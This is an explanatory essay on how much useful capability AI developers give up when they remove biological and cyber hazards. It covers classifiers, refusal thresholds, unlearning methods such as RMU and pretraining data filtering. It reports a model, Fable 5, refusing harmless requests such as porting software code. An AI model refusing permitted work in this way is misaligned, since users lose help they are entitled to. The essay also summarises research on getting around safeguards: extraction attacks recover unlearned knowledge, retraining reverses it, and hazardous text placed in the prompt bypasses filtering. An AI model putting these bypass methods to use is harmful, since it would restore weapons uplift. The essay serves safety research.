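# How much lost capability is acceptable when a hazard is removed from an AI system

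## What is traded, and how an exchange rate is calculated

Developers of general-purpose AI models try to keep them from helping anyone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The safeguards they use also stop some harmless work, because a nursing student and a would-be attacker can ask the same question about a virus in nearly the same words. Someone therefore has to decide how much lost usefulness to accept in exchange for a safeguard.

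A student who asked Claude Fable 5 for help with a biology course in June 2026 would probably have lost some capability to its safeguards. Fable 5 was then the most powerful model that Anthropic, a US AI company, had made generally available. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched it with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a 'Permanent Underclass'*, reported that users began complaining almost immediately about refusals of harmless requests. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, described a refused request that had little to do with biology. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program for analysing RNA sequencing data, and asked Fable 5 to help rewrite its code in another programming language. The model immediately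 refused on safety grounds.

A hazard here is a harmful use that a model would make easier. Collateral loss is the harmless or useful capability that disappears or that users can no longer reach when a developer removes a hazard. The exchange rate is how much collateral loss the developer accepts for a given reduction in hazard.

Removing a hazard without losing useful capability is hard because much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge has legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The relevant measure for safety is uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools give. A safeguard can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative).

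### Where a developer can remove a hazard

The earliest way to remove a hazard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Legitimate users then cannot get that knowledge from the model either, whatever their credentials. A developer can also use unlearning, which alters a finished model so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge. Unlearning tends to weaken the model in related subjects, so a model that has lost the weapons-related part of virology may also get worse at ordinary virology.

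The developer can instead leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse certain requests. Users then lose the answers it refuses to give, often to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. A single refusal can also lose them more than one answer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model runs a multi-step protein-design project, a refusal at any step ends the whole run.

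A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Users also lose answers when it blocks something harmless by mistake, though they lose only part of an answer's value if the developer uses a fallback, which passes the blocked request to a less capable model. Finally, a developer can limit a capability to vetted users, an arrangement called trusted access. The people who lose out are those who cannot pass the vetting or have to wait for it.

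Filtering and unlearning leave the model itself less capable, and that loss is hard to see and slow to reverse. The calculation is easiest to follow for refusals and classifiers, because a developer can count the loss request by request.

### The rule for a single request

Suppose a request arrives and the developer must either answer it or block it. Blocking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

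where p is the chance that the request is harmful, H is the expected harm of answering a harmful request, and B is the benefit lost by blocking a harmless one. The left side is the harm that blocking avoids on average, and the right side is the benefit that blocking destroys on average. Dividing through gives the break-even point: block when H is more than (1 − p)/p times as large as B.

Medicine has long used this reasoning in decision curve analysis, which judges diagnostic tests by the consequences of acting on them. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At 20% the odds are four to one against cancer, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A developer's blocking threshold also implies how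 bad one kind of error is relative to the other, even if nobody at the company wrote that down.

The chance p is estimated for the request, not for the individual sender, because the developer usually cannot tell who that is. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most of the 1,000 are curious or want to stay safe. The document adds that some tasks are so risky that the model should decline them even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. Under the break-even rule, this implies that one harmful answer outweighs 999,999 useful ones.

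For biology in general, p is tiny because there is so much harmless traffic. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions explaining the gene-editing tool CRISPR to a high-school student, and helping a graduate student whose PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, keeps failing. The known harmful requests are few. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that "hundreds" of users worldwide were known to have asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons or poisons the previous summer, most of them about poisons. That count is a minimum, because it leaves out anyone who disguised the question well enough to escape notice.

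H is an expected value, not the worst case. It is the severity of the outcome multiplied by how much the answer raises the chance of it. To use invented numbers, if an answer raised the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one in a million, H would be 0.01 deaths. If the same information is in any library, H is close to zero, however terrible the weapon. H is also smaller if an attacker who is refused can get the answer by rephrasing the question a few times. Estimating H for current models requires trials and forecasts.

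B is small for a homework question and may be large for a drug developer. Anthropic tells its models never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, which means B is not zero. If a fallback passes the request to a weaker model, B falls to the difference between the two models' answers. Fable 5 offered to hand Patro's job to an older model, Opus 4.8. Patro had already moved several programs to the new language, mostly with models from that family, so the loss was well short of total. A fallback also lowers H, because an attacker gets the weaker model's help too.

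### A worked example

In an invented example, a model receives a million biology requests, ten of them dangerous. A classifier blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. On average it blocks 9.9 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Running it makes sense only if blocking one dangerous request is worth more than answering about 1,000 harmless ones.

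A detector that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about nearly everyone it blocks if the base rate, the share of dangerous requests in the traffic, is low. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a paper on medical testing, demonstrates the effect with 500,000 simulated sets of test results. Changing how common a disease is doesn't change the test's error rates, but it does change the chance that a positive result is correct. In an invented example where one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a request the detector blocks is a hundred times more likely to be dangerous than the average request, but the chance is still only about one in 1,000.

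| Dangerous requests per million | Share of dangerous requests caught | Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per dangerous one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1% | about 1,010 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | about 101 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% | about 1,001 |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | about 101 |
| 1 | 99% | 1% | about 10,100 |

When the false-positive rate falls tenfold, the ratio falls tenfold too, to about 100. Catching 99.9% of the dangerous requests instead of 99% barely moves the ratio, because there are only ten of them to catch. (It does cut the number that slip through by nine tenths, which counts for a lot if H is huge.)

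The range of valuations that justify this classifier also has an upper limit. With the classifier running, the roughly 990,000 requests that still get answers include, on average, 0.1 dangerous ones. Blocking all of them would make sense only if one dangerous answer outweighed 9.9 million harmless ones. Anyone who puts the figure between 1,000 and 9.9 million should therefore run the classifier. Someone with a lower figure should switch it off, and someone with a higher one should stop the model answering biology questions at all. A very rough estimate of H may be enough to choose among these options.

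To say how much good the classifier does for a given valuation, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* supplies a formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous requests caught, specificity is the share of harmless ones let through, prevalence is the share of all requests that are dangerous, and w is the odds of a request being dangerous at which blocking it breaks even, here B/H. Suppose a developer values stopping one dangerous request as much as 5,000 harmless answers. Per million requests, the classifier stops 9.9 dangerous ones and blocks 10,000 harmless answers. That loss offsets two of the stopped requests, leaving a net gain equivalent to stopping 7.9 dangerous requests.

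### A stricter setting or a better detector

Classifiers of this sort typically give each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which blocking starts. Each possible threshold gives a point on a curve that plots the share of dangerous requests caught against the share of harmless ones blocked. The curve runs from answering everything to blocking everything. For a good detector, it climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so catching the last few dangerous requests means blocking more harmless ones per catch.

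Suppose the invented classifier also has a looser setting that catches 98% of dangerous requests and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Per million requests, the stricter setting stops 0.1 more dangerous requests than the looser one and blocks 5,000 more harmless ones. That is 50,000 lost answers per additional dangerous request stopped, a rate hidden by the classifier's overall average of about 1,000. The developer with a valuation of 5,000 should use the looser setting, where the net gain is 8.8 instead of 7.9.

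*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports tests of a filter that scores prompts for harmfulness, run at a range of thresholds. Stricter thresholds let fewer harmful prompts through to an answer but refused more legitimate ones. The best threshold depended on what the researchers measured. It was 0.60 for spotting harmful prompts and 0.74 for the complete system's final decisions on both harmful and harmless prompts.

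Moving along the curve trades usefulness for safety, or the reverse. A better detector shifts the curve, so the developer can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic describes its August 2026 update to Fable 5 in these terms. At launch, the classifier had a wide safety margin, meaning that it also blocked requests that were very probably harmless. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and in the company's tests biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research requests. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from better detection and how much from a looser setting without knowing the share of harmful requests missed before and after the update.

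False positives can also fall because the developer changes what it counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, and attributes part of the drop to a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities. That part could have occurred without any improvement in the detector.

The more alike harmful and harmless requests are, the less room there is to improve detection. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity, using harmless requests matched to harmful ones on the same topic. The main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests. Other classifiers blocked fewer but missed many of the harmful ones, and even the reference versions blocked 9 to 18 of 70 harmless requests. Low false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to these matched requests. A detector with a 1% false-positive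 rate across all traffic can therefore have a far higher rate for a virologist, whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

### Youden's J

A measure for comparing models should not reward refusing everything. Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, is the share of risky requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. The invented classifier scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A model that refuses every request scores zero, as does one that refuses none.

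Weidener and colleagues used J to compare 19 models on protein-design prompts that differed only in the biological risk of the target. The proportion of prompts refused ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and it was a poor guide to how well a model distinguished risky prompts from harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. The model that refused 94.6% cannot have scored above about 0.16, because with three equal groups of prompts it must have refused at least 84% of the harmless group. A high J on this test means that refusals increased with the target's risk, but it does not prove that they were right, since the riskier prompts were also plausible research requests.

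J leaves out the base rate and the stakes, so it is a bad tool for choosing a setting. Smits (2010) showed in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that picking the threshold with the highest J amounts to letting the prevalence of the condition determine how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a quarter of patients are ill, the procedure treats one missed patient as equal to three false alarms. With ten dangerous requests in a million, it would treat one miss as equal to about 100,000 wrongly blocked requests. If the number of dangerous requests doubled, that figure would drop to about 50,000, even though the harm from each missed attack and each lost answer would be unchanged.

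## Unlearning dangerous knowledge: what the benchmarks count as lost

Researchers estimate how much capability a model loses in unlearning by testing it before and after, because unlearning leaves no record of blocked requests to count. The estimate depends on what the tests cover.

The standard test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so a model that guesses at random would score about 25%.

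Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three colours. Green is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is. Red is directly dangerous, such as a recipe for smallpox or the means to attack a power grid. Yellow lies in between and includes expert virology and the reverse engineering of software. WMDP's questions are yellow, because a public list of red ones would itself help attackers. The researchers aim to delete yellow knowledge, hope that this removes red knowledge too, and keep as much green as possible. As a check, they tested a model on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Its scores were close to its WMDP scores, both before and after unlearning.

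This scheme counts all forgotten yellow knowledge as hazard removed, even if somebody needed it. WMDP has 228 questions on viral vectors, which are useful in gene therapy. Li and colleagues included the subject because they thought wide public access to it would bring little value and could do harm. A gene therapist might disagree, but a model that forgets the subject gets a better safety score. The researchers were more hesitant about chemistry. They used the chemistry questions to measure hazard but did not unlearn the subject, because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

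### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also built an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Each layer of a language model turns every word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU scrambles these numbers when the text is dangerous and tries to preserve them otherwise.

1. The developer collects a forget set of text close to the hazard. For biology, Li and colleagues used the scientific papers behind WMDP's questions. For cybersecurity they used passages from the code-sharing site GitHub.
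2. The developer collects a retain set of harmless text, in this case Wikipedia articles.
3. On the forget set, training pushes the activations at one fairly early layer towards a fixed random target. The forget loss is the average squared distance from that target.
4. On the retain set, training holds the activations at the same layer close to those of the original model. The retain loss is the average squared distance they have drifted.
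5. Training adjusts weights in that layer and the two before it to make the following sum as small as possible:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The weight α sets the algorithm's trade-off between forgetting and retention. Training accepts one more unit of retain loss only if the forget loss falls by at least α units. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B, all openly available models at the time. Both losses are squared distances between activations, so nobody can convert these values into attacks prevented or answers lost, even though they seem to weight harmless knowledge very heavily. The values also can't be compared across models, because the size of the random target differed between them.

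The choice of retain set probably matters more than α. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for it, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. With similar texts, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose, so they used general Wikipedia text instead. As a result, the retain loss barely reflects damage to a narrow field such as virology, whatever the value of α.

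### One removal, several prices

To measure what the models lost, Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU removed both the biology and the cybersecurity material.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
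| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Zephyr forgot 32.5 points of WMDP biology and lost 1.0 point of MMLU, which looks like a bargain. Dividing the points forgotten by the points lost gives very different answers for different subjects:

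| WMDP points forgotten per point lost | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, against all of MMLU | 32.5 | 22.3 | 37.1 |
| Biology, against college biology | 6.6 | 9.1 | 31.4 |
| Biology, against virology | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Cybersecurity, against all of MMLU | 15.8 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| Cybersecurity, against computer security | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When Zephyr unlearns biology, it loses about 26 times as much accuracy in virology as on MMLU as a whole. The overall score hides this because a subject of average size could lose 57 points and lower the total by only one. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, announcing the first version of the benchmark and method, described accuracy on MMLU as "nearly untouched", which was a fair description of the average. In the later paper, Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "unlearns too much", including introductory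 virology and computer security.

After unlearning, Zephyr scores about 25% in virology, which is what it would get by guessing. If only points above 25% count, it lost 97% of its virology score and 84% of its WMDP biology score, so it lost more of the harmless subject than of the hazardous one. In cybersecurity, the same correction makes the result look better than the raw ratio of 0.8 suggests, because Zephyr lost 50% of its computer security score and 83% of its WMDP cybersecurity score.

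The cybersecurity figures have another weakness. According to *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, only 46% of the correct answers in that part of WMDP share a keyword with the forget set, compared with 93% in biology, and many of those matches are coincidental. A model could forget the whole forget set and still answer the cybersecurity questions quite well, so a method that lowers the score to chance has probably removed knowledge well beyond those texts.

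### Retain Cost

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, turn this ratio upside down and call it Retain Cost:

Retain Cost = accuracy lost on the retain set / accuracy lost on the forget set

A lower Retain Cost is better. When RMU is used to make Zephyr forget biology, the Retain Cost is 0.03 if the retain set is all of MMLU and 0.82 if the retain set is virology.

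Retain Cost is part of RWKU+, a benchmark in which models have to forget 200 public figures, so its results may not carry over to weapons knowledge. Ye and colleagues tried seven methods on two models and found Retain Cost scores from 0.28 to 1.60. The methods with the lowest scores reduced the probability of the unwanted text. The method with the highest score trained the model on invented facts about the person to be forgotten, and destroyed more unrelated knowledge than targeted knowledge. It also made one of the models, Llama-3-8B, much more likely to fabricate answers elsewhere, which Retain Cost doesn't measure. On a separate test, the share of answers without fabrication fell from 71% to 38%.

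Like the classifier's overall ratio, Retain Cost is an average, so it can hide a higher rate of loss on the last points forgotten. On Llama-3-8B, the method with the lowest Retain Cost produced 45.5 points of forgetting at 0.28, and the next lowest produced 57.2 points at 0.33. Although the two averages are close, the Retain Cost of the extra 11.7 points alone is about 0.52.

### Boundary questions

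Even MMLU's virology questions are introductory, but a working virologist needs boundary knowledge, the harmless expert knowledge closest to the hazard. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya introduced WMDP++ in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026) to try to measure this knowledge. They divided each of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity parts into 25 topics and had the AI model GPT-5.2 write four harmless questions on each, or 100 per field. The questions cover subjects such as how a virus works or how defenders detect an attack, and are about as technical as the originals.

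The table applies the Retain Cost formula to their biology results for Zephyr-7B, which at the outset answered 98% of the boundary questions correctly.

| Method | WMDP points forgotten | MMLU points lost | Boundary points lost | Retain Cost on MMLU | Retain Cost on boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 34.3 | 1.1 | 51 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| ELM | 39.3 | 5.9 | 70 | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| NPO | 40.6 | 16.4 | 72 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
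| SimNPO | 20.3 | 11.3 | 31 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| OrthoGrad | 35.2 | 6.0 | 62 | 0.17 | 1.8 |

On MMLU, the worst method causes about 18 times as much loss as the best, but on the boundary questions all five cause nearly the same loss. The results for Llama-3-8B are similar, with boundary losses between 1.4 and 1.7. The methods differ a good deal in how far the damage spreads, but close to the hazard they mostly share the same tradeoff, in which a model that forgets more also loses more boundary knowledge.

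The size of these losses is uncertain. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only AI models checked the biology ones. Zephyr's 98% on the boundary biology questions is also suspicious for a small model that scored 66% on WMDP biology. The questions may be easier than intended, or their wording may give the answers away. A high starting score also leaves more room to fall. RMU removed 84% of Zephyr's above-chance score on hazardous biology and 70% on boundary biology. These losses are less lopsided than the raw drops of 34 and 51 points, but the boundary loss is still heavy for anyone who works in the field.

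RMU doesn't keep MMLU losses small on every model either. Unlearning biology lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 60% to 40%. Diamant and colleagues tuned that version themselves but used the Zephyr version released by RMU's developers, so some of the difference may come from the settings.

### Predicting the damage

If damage depends on closeness to the hazard, a developer might be able to estimate it in advance. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested this with 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each. They unlearned each set separately, using three methods on two models, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting various texts.

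Gradient ascent is a crude method that runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the error measure 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on unrelated topics. The gap between the same topic and unrelated topics was smaller on a quiz about the passages, where accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on unrelated topics.

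Su and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict, before unlearning, how much damage it would cause. For each forget set paired with a set of other texts, the models estimated the ratio of damage on the other texts to damage on the forget set, where 0 means perfectly selective forgetting and 1 means equal damage. The most informative single feature was the distance between the two sets in a numerical representation of meaning. On a topic the statistical models had never seen, the best one explained 58% to 89% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the unlearning method and the language model. The study did not include RMU, so its forecasts may not work for RMU or similar methods.

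A forecast lets a developer compare several possible forget sets and discard the worst before running the removal, but it doesn't reduce the capability lost in any given removal. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves that when a training step is hard enough, by a measure the model's owner can check beforehand, no change to the weights can meet the forgetting target without harming retained knowledge.

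### Which methods improve the trade

Changing α trades forgetting against damage, much as changing a classifier's threshold trades false positives against false negatives. To be an improvement, a method has to achieve the same forgetting with less damage.

The clearest evidence that entanglement increases the loss of other knowledge comes from *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026). They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text. For a share of training that varied between models, they directed what the model learned from biology articles into a small reserved group of weights, which made biology less entangled with everything else. They then unlearned biology from all six. At the same level of forgetting, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one under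 two methods, including RMU. Under the third method, the most entangled model lost only 1.3 times as much as the least entangled ones, a difference within the margin of error.

The drawback is that a developer has to make this choice while training the model, which makes it similar to leaving material out of the training data. The models tested were also tiny by current standards, with 254 million parameters. They lost more capability in fields close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, than in distant ones. Less entanglement still helped in these nearby fields under two of the methods, but the results for RMU were unclear.

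Changes that need fewer resources can also help. Ye and colleagues found that the invented facts in their most resource-intensive method often contradicted one another. When they made the facts consistent, accuracy on the forget set fell from 49% to 38%, while accuracy on the retain set stayed at about 57%. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) confirms that performance drops most on the retained examples closest to the forget set, and proposes showing the model those examples more often during unlearning.

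*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged and instead alters activations while the model runs. It cut Zephyr's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and lowered its MMLU score by 0.85 points. This is little improvement on RMU, which lowered MMLU by 1.0 point while also removing hazardous biology knowledge. MMLU is also a poor measure of what happens at the boundary between hazardous and harmless knowledge.

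Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, aims directly at the boundary. The method starts with about 2,000 harmless questions, each paired with a hazardous one on a similar subject. It records the model's activations on the harmless questions and finds the directions that account for 95% of their strength. It then blocks any change to the weights that would act along those directions:

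new weights = old weights + change × (I − VVᵀ)

V holds the protected directions, and multiplying by (I − VVᵀ) removes the part of an activation that lies along them. A harmless question whose activations lie entirely within those directions therefore passes through the edited layer exactly as it did before the edit. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, so most dimensions remained available for unlearning.

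On Qwen3.5-4B, the share of hazardous questions that got an answer fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered all 519 harmless test questions. This is a real improvement in the trade-off for teaching a model to refuse, but the method is much weaker at removing knowledge. Qwen's WMDP cybersecurity score fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Granite-4.2-3B's score fell by 10 points, but its MMLU score fell by 20. Ronchetti reports that whenever the hazard score dropped substantially, general knowledge dropped with it.

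Granite still scored 99.8% on the harmless boundary questions after losing those 20 points, because this score measures only whether the model answers, correctly or not. The model could give a user a useless answer without lowering its score. Ronchetti didn't compare the method with RMU, so it is unclear which works better.

### Is the knowledge really gone?

The main objection to unlearning is that it may only hide dangerous capabilities. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that common methods mask capabilities, which can resurface when someone modifies or attacks the model. They add that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it retains, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a way to break into a system. If they are right, developers accept the full collateral loss of useful capabilities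 but get only a fraction of the intended safety.

WMDP++ includes a test of the first claim. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and SimNPO both lowered the biology score from 69% to about 25%. Diamant and colleagues then tried hard to extract the missing answers, and their best result was 28% against RMU and 60% against SimNPO. SimNPO had apparently removed 43 points of hazardous knowledge, along with 71 points of boundary knowledge, but only 9 of the 43 points stayed removed. Counting only those 9 points raises its Retain Cost on the boundary questions from 1.6 to 7.9. RMU's removal was far more durable, though it left the model's answers to boundary questions no better than guesses.

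In unlearning's defense, most of these recoveries required full access to the model's weights, which users of a hosted service don't have. Without that access, extraction usually failed, but there were exceptions, including one method that raised Zephyr's score from 27% to 54% through conversation alone. Further training can also bring knowledge back, but Li and colleagues point out that a company hosting its own model can unlearn again just before putting it into service. They concede that this doesn't help once anyone can download the weights. In their test, further training on the cybersecurity texts restored the score after RMU. Ronchetti's method resisted 100 steps of such training, but the original drop was only about one point, so there was very little to recover.

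The claim that a model can rebuild removed knowledge is harder to answer. WMDP's yellow category partly addresses it by targeting the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge as well as its close neighbours. But a developer who wants to stop a model from reassembling a hazard has to keep removing components, and the more basic they are, the more people need them. Barez and colleagues warn that removal can also make the model itself less safe, because a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations.

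To limit the loss, Li and colleagues suggest trusted access to the original model for users such as virologists and security professionals. That leaves the dangerous knowledge in a working model, so keeping it from attackers depends on how well the company checks its customers.

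## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Unlearning tries to remove what training has already spread through a model's weights. A developer can avoid that problem by filtering the training data beforehand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch on differently filtered versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture, half of which was scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, and questions with answers.

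### A two-stage filter

1. A keyword list picks out suspicious documents. An AI model extracted technical terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and 6,178 terms made the final list. A document with at least two of them goes on to the second stage. The rest, more than 90%, stay in the training data without further checks.
2. A small classifier reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it is hazardous. The filter removes the document if the estimate is above a threshold.

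The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the final mixture. The weak filter treated web pages the same way but used the classifier on the final mixture, where it removed 4.96%. Running both stages on all the data added only 0.83% to the training computation, so the lost text is almost the only drawback of filtering.

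Much of that text was harmless. The keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That proportion is probably lower among ordinary web pages. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two stages together removed just 0.94% of web pages.

The weak filter's threshold was 0.0105, which leaves a very wide safety margin. If the classifier's estimates were accurate probabilities, the break-even rule would imply that keeping one hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. The later conference version by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) includes a sample of what this filter removed, such as a report on oil prices that mentions a COVID variant, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. None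 of these would be useful to a virologist, but the sample also contains a study of patients with hepatitis B and advice on modifying the antibiotic amoxicillin to work against resistant bacteria.

### What the filtered models lost

The table gives percentages of correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the WMDP questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, and the hazardous biology score uses the 868 that remained.

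| Filter on web pages | Filter on final mixture | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Retain Cost on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 44.9 | – |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong) | 35.4 | 43.2 | 0.23 |
| Keywords | Both stages (weak) | 34.0 | 44.8 | 0.01 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 43.9 | 0.13 |
| Both stages | Keywords | 36.8 | 43.2 | 0.28 |

The differences in MMLU scores may be mostly chance variation between training runs. On another general test, which asks for the last word of a passage, the model trained with the weak filter scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered one, and removing virology probably didn't cause that. The fall in hazardous knowledge is clearer but incomplete. The weak filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. In a harder format that doesn't show the options together, the filtered models did little better than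 guessing.

The study gives less evidence about the loss in biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested general biology with MMLU's school and college questions and describe filtering's effects on general abilities as minor, but they show the biology result only as a bar in a chart. They left virology out of this test because it overlaps with WMDP. RMU did some of its worst damage in virology, so filtering could be just as harmful to a model's usefulness for virologists without affecting any of the general-ability scores.

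Anthropic ran a similar experiment with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on hazardous WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the model's lead over guessing. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose, or on MMLU's biology and chemistry questions. They could have removed more hazardous knowledge with a stricter threshold, but they found that overly aggressive filtering mainly damages performance in chemistry and biology.

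Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's test results can be misleading. A large model following written instructions was their most accurate classifier on AI-written test documents. But when they added it as a second filtering stage, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions.

### Retraining and open-book questions

Filtering's main advantage over unlearning is that it is harder to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues retrained filtered models on hazardous papers to see how quickly the knowledge would return. Earlier safeguards for downloadable models had failed within several hundred training steps, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, another method, which scrambles a model's activations on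 dangerous topics.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 10,000-step retraining run costs only about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the real obstacle is finding good material to retrain on. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would probably be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues concede that nobody knows how good the collection would have to be.

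An attacker may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by putting the hazardous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered and unfiltered models all did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of safeguards they tested failed when the model was retrained and then given the abstract with the question.

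The importance of this weakness depends on uplift, or how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, an attacker who has found the right paper can read it without help. They also meant their test questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so the test shows that filtered models can read a dangerous text, but not that they can supply the expertise to use it.

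### Selective Gradient Masking

When a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as if there were no filter. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, try to limit the damage from such errors with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The model trains on everything, but a small reserved group of weights takes in the dangerous subject, and the developer deletes that group at the end. Training handles text in one of three ways:

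- Text labelled as dangerous runs through the whole model but changes only the reserved weights.
- A portion of the text labelled as harmless runs through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the model learns to work without them.
- All other text, including anything with an uncertain label, trains the whole model as usual.

The method tolerates labelling errors because the reserved weights soon specialise in the dangerous subject. Once they handle most of it, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too, so removing them also removes the knowledge gained from that text.

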